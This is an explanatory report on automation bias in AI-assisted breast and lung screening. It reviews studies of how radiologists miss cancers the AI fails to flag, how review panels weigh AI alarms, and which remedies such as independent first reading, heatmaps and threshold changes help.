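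People concentrating on one thing can overlook something large elsewhere. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and about 83% did not notice it. Radiologists may also not realize that they have searched less. *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* cites a study in which people looked at a scene for three seconds and were then no better than chance at identifying where they had looked.

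A normal result can also make further searching seem pointless. In Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study, Swedish radiologists took an average of 21 seconds to double-read an examination without AI and 13 seconds with it. Faster reading does no harm if radiologists skip only what they don't need to examine, but it can also accompany missed cancers. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) cites older research on computer-aided detection (CAD), the simpler software that preceded today's AI. When CAD marks were visible from the start, readers worked faster and found a smaller share of the cancers.

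Finally, a radiologist may see the cancer but demand more evidence before calling it suspicious when the AI hasn't flagged it. This is reasonable to some extent, because cancer is less common in examinations the AI doesn't flag. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Zeng, Houssami and colleagues, 2024) reviews seven studies, including one of the 122,969 Norwegian examinations discussed earlier. At the threshold used in that study, the AI flagged about a tenth of the examinations. Counting interval cancers, about one in 128 women had cancer overall, compared with one in 17 of those flagged and one in 520 of those not flagged.

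Suppose a radiologist notices a faint distortion in a woman's examination, and such distortions are 50 times as common in women with cancer as in healthy women. Without the AI's result, the odds of cancer start at about 1 to 127, and the distortion raises them to 50 to 127, a probability of 28%. If the AI has not flagged the examination, the odds start at 1 to 521 and rise to 50 to 521, or about 9%. A radiologist who recalls women with at least a 10% chance of cancer would recall this woman in the first case but not in the second.

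The calculation treats the AI's result and the distortion as separate pieces of evidence. If the AI is bad at detecting distortions in dense tissue, the lack of a flag provides almost no information about this one, and the radiologist should still recall her. Radiologists seldom know the software's weaknesses well enough to make that exception.

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' results suggest that radiologists using AI required stronger evidence to call a finding suspicious, and that this explains many of the cancers they caught without AI but missed with it. The radiologists judged 572 readings suspicious without AI. With AI, they changed 168 of these to normal, including 57 readings of women with cancer. They changed only six readings from normal to suspicious. Of the 168 readings changed to normal, 161 had been in the weakest suspicious category, and radiologists seldom changed a stronger rating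 to normal. However, they read the images on two occasions weeks apart, so they may have overlooked some of these lesions the second time instead of dismissing them.

### The eye-tracking experiment

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested how a wrong AI result affects experienced readers. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with Lunit's AI software, which marked every region that scored at least 10 out of 100. Cameras tracked their eye movements both times.

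The team chose the cases so that the AI would often be wrong. The AI had detected 26 cancers, missed 14, and raised a false alarm on 14 of the 20 healthy women. On the 14 cancers it had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI (about 10 cancers) to 39% with it (five or six).

The change in eye movements was much smaller. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with AI and 0.47 without, a difference of less than one fixation over a 25-second reading. Fixations were also slightly shorter with AI, at 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports these shorter fixations for the missed cancers, but the team's abstract reports them for the false alarms.

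*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) attributes the undetected lesions to reduced search effort. But the change in gaze was small and seems unlikely to explain why readers missed nearly half the cancers. They probably looked at some of them and decided they were harmless.

The false alarms support this explanation. With AI, the share of the 14 healthy women with false alarms whom readers correctly sent home rose from 21% to 39%. If readers had simply followed the AI's marks, they would have recalled more of these women. AuntMinnie describes one healthy woman with three marks on her images, scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers recalled her without AI, and two did with it. The low scores may have reassured them. The AI seems to have made readers less willing to recall anyone in these two groups, which helped the healthy women but harmed those with cancer.

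Readers always used the AI on their second reading, and no comparison group read the images twice without it, so readers might have become stricter anyway. However, the team found that gaze changed only on cases where the AI was wrong, which counts against that explanation. The study used one company's software, and its readers had little experience working with AI.

### Experiments with invented AI advice

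An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found a larger effect. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) describes how 27 radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into the standard BI-RADS categories, which range from normal to highly suspicious and guide what a doctor does next. The radiologists believed an AI was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten were correct, to build the radiologists' trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

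Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, gives the share of mammograms that radiologists put in the correct category.

| Experience | Radiologists | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years' experience, got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. But each radiologist saw correct and wrong suggestions on different mammograms, so some of the gap in accuracy could come from differences in difficulty. Choosing the wrong category also doesn't always mean missing a cancer.

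Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, measured missed cancers directly, on chest X-rays. Radiologists read the same 90 films four times, at least a month apart, first without AI and then with three versions of an invented AI. Half the films showed lung cancer, and the AI wrongly called four of the cancers normal. The results include five radiologists, who missed an estimated 2.7% of those four cancers without AI and between 20.7% and 33.0% with it. Each percentage is based on only 20 readings, so the increase is more certain than its size.

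Bernstein and colleagues also cite an older mammography experiment by Alberdi and colleagues, who gave CAD to one group of readers and not to another. For cancers the CAD had missed, readers identified cancer in 21% of readings with CAD and 46% without it.

People may follow wrong advice in this way whatever its source. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, but some were told it came from an AI and others that it came from a human expert. The advice reduced accuracy by similar amounts in both groups.

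### Which findings the AI misses

A reviewer can catch a cancer the AI missed only if people can find it. The Norwegian study in Zeng and colleagues' review shows how much the AI's misses overlap with those of ordinary double reading.

| | Cancers radiologists found at screening | Interval cancers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flagged | 653 | 92 | 745 |
| AI did not flag | 99 | 113 | 212 |

The AI missed 13% of the cancers that radiologists had found and 55% of those that appeared later. If its errors had been unrelated to theirs, it would have missed about 22% of each group, and the number of cancers missed by both the AI and the radiologists would have been about 45 instead of 113. So even radiologists unaffected by the AI would have found fewer than half of the cancers it missed.

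Some of the 113 were probably impossible to find at the time. An interval cancer may have grown since the screening or been invisible on the mammogram. *Retrospective Review of Missed Cancer Detection and Its Mammography Findings* cites studies in which about a third of newly diagnosed breast cancers were visible in hindsight on earlier mammograms.

In a smaller Spanish study in the same review, the AI left 13 cancers unflagged at its chosen threshold, all of them interval cancers. If the readers had performed as they did originally, a human check of the unflagged examinations would have found no additional cancers.

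The AI's misses tended to be smaller than the cancers it detected, and most were invasive. In a Swedish study in the review, the AI gave low scores to seven of 68 cancers. Six of the seven appeared in dense breasts as lumps with spiky edges, a classic sign of cancer. Three measured 7 mm or less, but another three measured 20 mm. The study counted only cancers that radiologists had found at screening, so it provides no information on cancers that both they and the AI would miss.

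Both radiologists and software have blind spots on chest X-rays. *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation* (Tugwell-Allsup, England and Owen, 2025) shows lung cancers that radiologists had overlooked at the top of the lungs and around the hila, where the large vessels and airways enter. Ribs, collarbones or blood vessels hide tumours in these places. The software marked many of the overlooked cancers when the team ran it on the old films, but the team also cites an algorithm whose sensitivity was only 50–64% in such areas. In one of the team's cases, both the radiologist and the software called a 71-year-old former smoker's film normal. A CT scan ten months later showed advanced cancer near the hilum.

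Other chest X-ray data show less overlap between what the AI misses and what radiologists miss. *Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* reports that radiologists had missed eight of 65 nodules or masses, and that the AI found seven of those eight. Radiologists had also found some nodules that the AI missed. The count includes only nodules that other readers identified, so it may leave out those that are hardest to see.

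### Whether the experiments exaggerate the effect

AI errors are much rarer in practice than in these experiments. The AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases in the eye-tracking study and on 12 of 40 in Dratsch and colleagues' test set. In the Norwegian data, about one in 1,240 examinations had a cancer that radiologists could find but the AI did not flag. A radiologist reading 5,000 mammograms a year would see about four such cases. For this reason, Sánchez argues that Dratsch's results show that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not how large the effect is in routine screening.

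Filling a test with AI errors increases the total number of misses, but it does not necessarily increase the share of AI errors that readers miss. Frequent errors might even reduce that share, because readers who keep seeing mistakes have reason to stop trusting the AI. Readers could still have performed worse in the experiments than they would in practice, because no patient depended on their decisions and many were new to the software.

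Rarity could make the problem worse. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, as the previous section explained, and cancer is about four times rarer among unflagged examinations than in the Norwegian programme as a whole. A long run of correct results also gives radiologists good reason to trust the software. In an editorial quoted by Hall, the Vienna radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to an AI working well might overlook a change after a software update. Because interval cancers appear months or years later, radiologists get no immediate sign that they were wrong to agree with the AI.

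None of these experiments varied how often the AI was wrong, so they can't show whether rarity makes radiologists more or less likely to catch an error. The best evidence on the net effect comes from the MASAI trial, where AI errors were as rare as they are in practice and interval cancers did not become more common. The trial's design provided some protection because radiologists first read the images without the AI's marks, although they could see its risk score.

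The Norwegian counts show how automation bias and a good overall result can occur together. If seeing the AI's output made radiologists less likely to find the cancers it missed, by the same proportion as in the eye-tracking study (from 71% to 39%), they would find about 54 of the 99 cancers in the lower left of the table and miss the other 45. But the AI also flagged 92 interval cancers that double reading had missed. If radiologists acted correctly on about half of those flags, the total number of cancers found would stay about the same. This is a rough estimate, partly because the AI may have flagged the wrong part of the breast in some of the 92 cases. The women who benefited would also be different from the 45 whose cancers were missed.

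### Reading before seeing the AI's output

The obvious remedy is for radiologists to reach their own conclusion before seeing the AI's. US regulators required this for computer-aided detection (CAD). According to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, the Food and Drug Administration told radiologists to interpret the mammogram before looking at the CAD marks and not to disregard a finding because CAD hadn't marked it.

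Radiologists who read an image before seeing the AI's recommendation can search it without the AI's influence, but the recommendation can still sway their final decision. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a simulation by Pesapane and colleagues in Milan, in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. Radiologists followed the altered advice in 36.1% of cases when they saw it first, and changed a correct answer to match it in 33.9% when they read the mammogram first.

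The second part of the CAD rule may therefore matter more. If the AI's output can prompt a radiologist to add a finding but never to remove one, a wrong normal result cannot undo a correct first reading. PRAIM's safety-net alerts work this way. However, the AI then cannot help radiologists discard their own false alarms, which was its main benefit in Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study. Radiologists might also read less carefully the first time if they expect an alert to catch their mistakes.

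Even without such a rule, radiologists who read a scan before seeing the AI's output can end up mainly adding findings. In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust*, radiologists assessed CT scans for lung nodules and then saw the AI's output. They changed which nodules they had marked in 27 of 140 assessments, adding nodules in 23 of those.

Letting radiologists choose whether to see the AI's output offers less protection. In experiments by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, participants had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion. They clicked it for 84% of the mammograms and still followed many of the wrong suggestions.

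A programme with two readers can keep one of them unaware of the AI's output, or use the AI as a separate reader. Brancato, Magni and colleagues (2025) found in simulated double reading that using an AI as an independent second reader raised sensitivity without lowering specificity (*AI-supported approaches for mammography single and double reading*). The first reader still judges the images independently, although whoever settles disagreements will see both results.

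### Showing the AI's uncertainty

Standard software gives a suspicion score without showing how reliable that score is. Researchers presented a possible alternative at the Radiological Society of North America meeting that ended on 3 December 2026. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes how it sorts results into three zones. Two zones mark positive or negative results as reliable, and the third marks results for which radiologists should rely on their own assessment.

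| | Sensitivity | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 61.7% | 66.4% |
| With standard AI | 73.3% | 71.1% |
| With the three zones | 95% | 94.6% |

The gain in sensitivity was large, but specificity and overall AUC did not differ significantly between the three ways of reading. The test was also very unlike screening. In a real programme, the negative predictive value, which is the share of normal results that are correct, is more than 99%. A value of 66.4% means that a large share of the test cases were cancers. Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, said the framework needs larger reader studies and testing in varied screening populations.

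The zones should help most when the AI is unsure, because radiologists then know to ignore a result that might have misled them. They could do harm when the AI makes a confident error, because the software would label a wrong normal result as reliable and give the radiologist more reason to accept it than a plain score would. An overall sensitivity figure doesn't show how often that happened.

### Explaining the AI's output

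Heatmaps are the usual way to explain an AI's output on an image. They colour the areas that most influenced the result. In Pesapane and colleagues' simulation, adding heatmaps roughly halved the bias. The share of altered recommendations that radiologists followed fell from 36.1% to 17.8% when the AI came first, and from 33.9% to 17.2% when the radiologist came first. The least experienced readers improved most, with their share falling from 41.7% to 20.0% when the AI came first.

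The heatmaps may have given radiologists an advantage they would not have in practice. The researchers altered the AI's recommendations but not its heatmaps, so a heatmap could contradict the false recommendation beside it. When a real AI misses a cancer, its heatmap probably won't highlight it either. The session with heatmaps also came last, after the radiologists had read the same images twice.

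Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues tested explanations on more radiologists and found no benefit. Their two experiments had 92 participants, who rated each breast in 15 mammograms. Eight of the AI's 30 suggestions were wrong. Participants were right 78% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct and 28% when it was wrong. In one experiment, one group saw only the suggestion, a second also had a heatmap, and a third had the heatmap and a chart of features such as the lesion's shape and density. The three groups made similar numbers of errors. Participants opened the heatmap in 83% of the cases where they could, so the result isn't due to their ignoring it. However, more than half of the participants read fewer than ten mammograms a week, and specialists might use explanations better.

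In Bernstein and colleagues' experiment, the invented AI drew a box around the suspicious area on some versions of the films it called abnormal. Radiologists missed 20.7% of the four wrongly cleared cancers in the session with boxes, compared with 33.0% in an otherwise similar session without them, although those four films had no box in either session. The team suggests that the boxes saved effort on other films, leaving radiologists more attention for these four. Practice could also explain the difference, because the session with boxes was always the last of the four sessions.

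Explanations can also increase trust without improving judgement. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, all three kinds of explanation made ten radiologists more willing to adopt an AI, but this doesn't mean they would read scans more accurately with it. Pesapane writes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the model's output but not why, and that it can make a wrong result more convincing. Heatmaps are also of limited use for the misses discussed here, because the software has nothing to highlight when it finds nothing suspicious.

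### Warnings and training

Telling people that the AI can be wrong has had mixed results. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports that people who learned about CAD's drawbacks beforehand relied on it less but still benefited from it. But in Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues' second experiment, radiologists who first watched a video about the limitations of medical AI made about as many errors as those who watched a video about its strengths or no video. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites an experiment in which clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after researchers told them the system was unreliable.

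A general warning gives a radiologist no way to tell which results are wrong. A radiologist who becomes equally suspicious of all of them will also reject correct results, which far outnumber the wrong ones. Training radiologists on the AI's specific weaknesses, such as its known trouble with spiky masses in dense breasts, might work better, but none of these studies tested it.

AI errors can also mislead doctors who have had longer training. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases with a language model. One group received advice with serious errors planted in half of the cases, and reasoned less accurately than the group that received unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, so the course may still have reduced the effect.

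Pesapane recommends that radiologists write a one-line note each time they disagree with the AI. After a year, these notes would show where the tool fails in their own department. They would not include cases in which both were wrong, unless someone added the interval cancers later.

Radiologists may also hesitate to contradict an AI if the patient's record will show that they did. Bernstein and colleagues tested this by telling radiologists in one session that nobody would keep the AI's results. In that session, radiologists missed the four cancers the AI had wrongly cleared 26.7% of the time, compared with 33.0% when the results would stay on file, but the difference could be due to chance. Deleting the results would make errors harder to investigate.

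### Lowering the threshold

Taib and colleagues conclude that manufacturers should set thresholds to avoid missed cancers, because readers seem able to dismiss false alarms. At a lower threshold, the AI marks some of the findings it would otherwise miss, which gives the radiologist a reason to look at them.

Lowering the AI's threshold for flagging an examination reduces missed cancers but adds many false alarms. Zeng and colleagues pooled results for Transpara, the software used in MASAI, at different thresholds on its ten-point scale. At a threshold of 9, the AI missed about 12 cancers in every 10,000 examinations and raised 1,077 false alarms. At a threshold of 3, it missed about two and raised 7,183, or roughly 600 more false alarms for each additional cancer flagged. These figures are approximate because the pooled studies used different versions of the software and some did not count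 interval cancers.

Taib and colleagues add that no change should increase the number of marks, which is hard to achieve with a lower threshold unless the software itself improves. In their study, the median reading time was 25 seconds for examinations with no marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more. Radiologists who see too many false marks may also stop taking them seriously. In an early study of CAD cited in *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, radiologists rejected 97.4% of the marks.

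## How reviewers judge the AI's alarms

Most flags in screening are false alarms. Accepting one sends a healthy person for needless tests, while rejecting a correct flag leaves a cancer untreated. In UK breast screening, arbitration panels often decide whether to accept a flag, and Warren and colleagues have tested in detail how these panels handle flags from an AI.

### Arbitration with AI as the second reader

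The team compared two versions of double reading on the same 45,602 women, after excluding those whose images the AI could not process. In the human arm, both readers' decisions came from the original screening, mostly in 2016. In the AI arm, Google's AI replaced the second reader. One of the two London centres sent only disagreements to arbitration, while the other sent every case that either reader wanted to recall.

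Pairs drawn from 22 NHS readers then made 8,732 arbitration decisions across the two arms. The readers averaged 13.5 years' experience, but only one had used AI before. They prepared with a ten-minute video and 100 example cases that showed the AI's output and the true outcome. Each pair looked at the current mammogram, and any from the previous screening round, before seeing the first reader's opinion. In the AI arm, the pair also saw boxes around the areas the AI had flagged as suspicious, but no scores.

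Within 39 months of the mammogram, 723 of the women had a cancer diagnosis. The original screening found 352 of these cancers, another 136 were interval cancers, and the next screening round, about three years later, found the other 235. In the table, "before" counts a woman as recalled if either reader wanted to recall her.

| | Human arm, before arbitration | Human arm, after | AI arm, before arbitration | AI arm, after |
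|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, cancers found at the original screening | 100.0% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Sensitivity, interval cancers | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Sensitivity, next-round cancers | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Sensitivity, all cancers | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

The first row is 100% by definition because it covers only cancers the original readers found. The overall sensitivities look low because they include cancers that grew or became visible only after the mammogram.

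In the AI arm, arbitration panels cleared about 3,900 of the about 5,300 healthy women whom the first reader or the AI would have recalled. They also cleared 117 women who had cancer or were later diagnosed with it, one for every 33 healthy women cleared.

Most of the AI's advantage disappeared during arbitration. Beforehand, the AI arm had picked out 124 of the 371 later cancers, compared with 51 in the human arm. Afterwards, the figures were 31 and 21. Counting every kind of cancer, the AI arm detected nine more after arbitration, a difference that could be due to chance. Warren and colleagues conclude that AI as second reader was no worse than a human, within a preset margin of five percentage points, but did not lead to earlier detection.

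That result is disappointing because the AI had done well by itself. Imperial College London's *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists* describes a companion study of 115,973 screening examinations, in which the AI detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women and the first human reader detected 7.54.

Arbitrations rose by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. At the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, they more than doubled, from 891 to 2,158. At the other centre, where the human readers already sent many more cases to arbitration, they rose by 22%. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would still fall by 40%, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. On the same assumption, the published counts give a saving of about 34%. Either way, the most difficult decisions make up a larger share of the remaining work.

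### Cancers the AI flagged and the readers dismissed

The AI had flagged 93 of the 117 women with cancer whom the panels dismissed. The original screening had found 13 of these 93 cancers; 28 were interval cancers and 52 were next-round cancers. Specialists who took no part in the arbitration marked where each cancer was, or would later appear, in 84 of the 93 women.

| What the AI had marked | Women |
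|---|---|
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer and at least one other area | 20 |
| One cancer but not another in the same woman | 4 |
| Only areas without cancer | 36 |

In the last group, a panel would have looked inside the AI's box, found nothing suspicious and sent the woman home, which would have been reasonable given what the AI had shown them. Counting these 36 cases as correct alarms gives the AI credit for being right for the wrong reason.

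Some of those right answers were probably luck. The AI marked at least one area in 7% of healthy women, so it would have flagged about 26 of the 371 later cancers even if it had no ability to detect them. It flagged about 105, and marked the right place in about 57 of those.

The other 48 dismissals are harder to excuse, since the AI had put a box around a real cancer. False marks may have contributed to some of them, because a reader who sees that two of three boxes plainly contain nothing has some reason to doubt the third. The 93 women had an average of 1.27 false marks, compared with 0.52 among all women with cancer.

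Earlier mammograms were probably the most important influence. Readers compare a suspicious area with the same area three years before, because a cancer usually grows and a harmless feature usually stays the same. Google's AI doesn't analyse earlier images. About 75% of the 93 women had them, compared with 51% of all women sent to arbitration in the AI arm. Readers reported that earlier images had changed their decision in about two-thirds of the cases that had them. Since all of these decisions were dismissals, the earlier images must have led readers to decide against about 46 recalls that would have been correct.

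Earlier images are still useful, since comparing them with the new ones no doubt helped readers clear many healthy women. But a slow-growing cancer may change little in three years, and one that was already faintly visible last time can look like a stable feature of the breast. An AI trained on pairs of mammograms might distinguish these cases better, and Warren and colleagues recommend adding earlier images, among other changes.

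It is also unclear how many of the later cancers anyone could have acted on. As the previous section mentioned, about a third of newly diagnosed breast cancers are visible in hindsight on earlier mammograms. A conference abstract in the European Society of Radiology's *Research Presentation Session* suggests a similar share for AI. A commercial system analyzed the previous year's images of 400 women with cancers found at screening. Radiologists had read those images as negative, but the AI marked the correct place in 158 of the 400 cases (39.5%).

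Hindsight makes both figures look better than they would in practice. The radiologist who checked the AI's marks knew where the cancer had appeared, and every woman in the analysis had cancer, so the abstract gives no count of the false alarms that would have accompanied those 158 marks. In the NHS study, the AI flagged about 30 healthy women for every later cancer it flagged, and about 55 for every later cancer it marked in the right place. A woman whose flag did not point to an obvious cancer therefore had a 2–3% chance of a later diagnosis, whereas about 20% of the women the panels recalled had cancer. A panel applying its usual standard would dismiss most such flags, and would be right to unless it saw something in the image that set a particular woman apart.

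Even a correct recall might not have led to a diagnosis, because further tests in 2016 could have missed a tumour that became detectable in 2019. The study can't show whether this would have happened, because it used old images and the decisions didn't affect any patient's care. Readers might also behave differently when a wrong dismissal could harm someone. They worked outside normal hours, in batches of ten cases, and knew that researchers would analyse their choices. The same readers arbitrated both arms under the same conditions, so the comparison between the arms is more reliable than the absolute figures.

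### Which false alarms readers reject

Some false alarms are much easier to recognise than others. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, measured this using mammograms from 220 women at a French breast centre, 85 of whom had cancer. Either a radiologist or a commercial AI read each mammogram first and drew boxes around suspicious areas. Each of four other radiologists then reviewed all 220 cases, could accept, reject or add to the boxes, and made the final decision.

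For half the cases, the second reader knew whether the boxes came from a person or the AI. The team set the AI's threshold so that its sensitivity matched the radiologists' average of about 84%. At that threshold, the AI's specificity was 71.5%, compared with 84.5% for the radiologists, so it produced many more false alarms.

| What the AI had wrongly marked | Second readers rejected the mark |
|---|---|
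| Macrocalcifications | 29 of 46 (63%) |
| Microcalcifications | 81 of 177 (46%) |
| Masses | 9 of 42 (21%) |

Macrocalcifications are coarse calcium deposits that are nearly always harmless and have a familiar look. Microcalcifications are finer and can be an early sign of cancer, so a reader has to judge their shape and pattern. A benign mass can look much like a malignant one on a mammogram, and doctors usually need ultrasound to tell them apart. A reader who keeps a false alarm on a mass may simply be requesting an ultrasound.

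In Sossavi and colleagues' French study, second readers rejected about half of all false alarms, whether a radiologist or the AI had raised them. Warren's panels rejected 74% of the AI's false alarms. They worked in pairs and had earlier images for many women, and about one in 15 of their cases was cancer. The French readers worked alone without earlier images, and more than a third of the women whose images they read had cancer. Sossavi and colleagues warn against treating their percentages as estimates for a real programme. At the cancer rate of ordinary screening, their readers would have recalled about 21% of women when the AI read first, which no programme would accept.

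The second readers were also more willing to correct the AI than to correct a colleague. When first readers were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the first reader was the AI. Telling the second readers whether the AI or a colleague had gone first raised their correction rate from 13.6% to 19.1%. Sossavi and colleagues take this as a sign of healthy scepticism toward the AI, but the AI's mistakes may simply have been easier to spot. A radiologist would seldom mark an obviously harmless calcification, so radiologists' false alarms are probably more convincing.

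Scepticism also led the second readers to dismiss 13 cancers that the AI had correctly flagged, mostly small masses and faint asymmetries. They dismissed no cancers that a human first reader had marked. Final decisions were correct less often when the AI read first (80.8%) than when a radiologist did (85.0%), because the second readers did not dismiss all of the AI's extra false alarms.

Calcifications seem to be a common source of false alarms. Microcalcifications made up about a third of the AI's false marks in the French study. In Warren's study, which used a different product, 12 of the 21 readers who answered a survey said the AI marked too many calcifications. A German study described below found no cancer behind one group of calcification alarms. False alarms that readers learn to expect may do extra harm if readers start dismissing all calcification marks, since some microcalcifications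 are cancers.

### Consensus panels in live screening

In live screening, radiologists on review panels have been very suspicious of alarms raised by the AI alone. In the Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists and Lunit's AI independently read the mammograms of 54,991 women between April 2021 and June 2022. If any of the three flagged an examination, radiologists held a consensus discussion to decide whether to recall the woman. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, compared the outcomes by which readers had flagged the examination.

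| Flagged by | Examinations | Recalled | Cancers found | Share of recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4% |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25.0% |
| Two radiologists, not AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5% |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34.2% |

Panels were three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by one radiologist as one flagged only by the AI, yet the AI's flags led to the detection of twice as many cancers. The difference in cancers was larger where two readers agreed. Panels recalled 57% of the 629 women flagged by two radiologists and found nine cancers. In a group of almost the same size flagged by the AI and one radiologist, they recalled 39% and found 61 cancers.

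Without the AI's flags, radiologists would have missed 19 cancers in that screening round, some of them serious. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* shows the images of a 55-year-old woman whom neither radiologist had flagged. She had a 9 mm invasive cancer that had already spread to a lymph node.

The 22% cancer rate is an average for the 86 women whom panels found most worrying among those flagged only by the AI. The women they came close to recalling were probably less likely to have cancer, so the rate doesn't show that panels should have recalled many more. If panels had recalled women flagged only by the AI as often as those flagged by one radiologist, they would have recalled about 180 more women. If 3.4% of those had cancer, as in the radiologists' group, the extra recalls would have found about six cancers. Checking that guess would require following the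 1,800 dismissed women for several years. Lars Grimm of Duke University raised the need for longer follow-up in an editorial on the study.

The comparison between the two kinds of paired flag is better evidence that panels gave too much weight to colleagues and too little to the AI. It doesn't depend on what happened to the women the panels didn't recall, because any missed cancers would only add to the totals, and there is no reason to think most of them were in the group flagged by two radiologists. However, panels may have recalled some women in that group because of symptoms the AI could not consider, such as a lump, which needs further tests whatever the mammogram shows.

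Panels in a German study acted on the AI's alarms much more often. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) added Transpara to ordinary double reading for 15,356 women. The radiologists read the images without the AI's output. Every examination with the top score of 10 went to a consensus meeting, where the radiologists could see that output. The table includes GEMINI, the Scottish study in which the AI also read after two humans.

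| | Flagged by AI only | Recalled | Cancers found | Flags per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenTrustCAD | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 99 |
| GEMINI | 1,345 | 55 (4.1%) | 11 | 122 |
| Lehnen and colleagues | 861 | 149 (17.3%) | 10 | 86 |

The German panels recalled almost four times the share of AI-only cases that the Swedish panels did, but found only slightly more cancers per flag. If the populations and software were similar enough to compare, this would suggest that the Swedish panels did not dismiss many cancers that further tests could have found at the time. But with 10 cancers in one study and 19 in the other, the comparison can't rule out a real difference. PRAIM can't help settle this yet because the outcomes of the safety-net alerts its readers rejected are still unknown.

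How much a dismissed alarm matters also depends on the type of cancer. Of the ten cancers that only the AI found in the German study, nine were invasive, and all nine were a slow-growing type that responds to hormone treatment. The AI missed 13 cancers that radiologists found, including four that were triple-negative, an aggressive type. Based on these small numbers, the extra cancers a panel would find by following every AI alarm would mostly be ones for which a delay may do less harm.

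Lehnen and colleagues also looked for a better way to choose which alarms reach the panel. None of the score-10 cases that the AI had flagged only for calcifications, with a moderate score for the area, turned out to be cancer. Removing these cases and adding masses with a score of 9 would have raised the AI's sensitivity from 88.7% to 93.0%, but AI flags would have risen from 1,223 to at least 1,759. The team also found and tested this rule on the same data, so another programme would need to confirm it.

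### Why people misjudge what an alarm is worth

An experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) suggests two reasons for such errors. Professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays with or without an AI's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The history made their assessments more accurate, but the AI's predictions did not consistently do so. The researchers compared the radiologists' stated probabilities with those that correct reasoning would give, and found that the radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight relative to their own. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of what they had seen themselves, when both often came from the same features of the image.

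Both mistakes are easy to see in the arithmetic. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the odds of cancer after seeing both are

final odds = starting odds × L_reader × L_AI

where each L is the number of times more common that evidence is in women with cancer than in women without it. Google's AI marked at least one area in 94% of the cancers found at the original screening and in 7% of healthy women, so L_AI is about 13.

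Suppose a woman's starting chance of cancer is 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. A reader sees a faint shadow that is twice as common in women with cancer, and the AI flags the examination, which is 13 times as common in women with cancer. Together these raise the odds to 26 to 99, a chance of 21%. If the reader gives the AI half the weight it deserves, the formula uses the square root of 13, about 3.6, instead of 13. The odds then rise only to 7.2 to 99, or 7%. A reader who recalls women with at least a 10% chance of cancer would mistakenly not recall her.

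Suppose instead that the AI flagged the examination because of the same shadow. Among women with such a shadow, a flag might be only three times as common in those with cancer as in those without it, because the AI reacts to the shadow whether or not it is malignant. The correct odds are then 6 to 99, or 6%. A reader who treats the flag as new evidence would still arrive at 21% and recall the woman unnecessarily.

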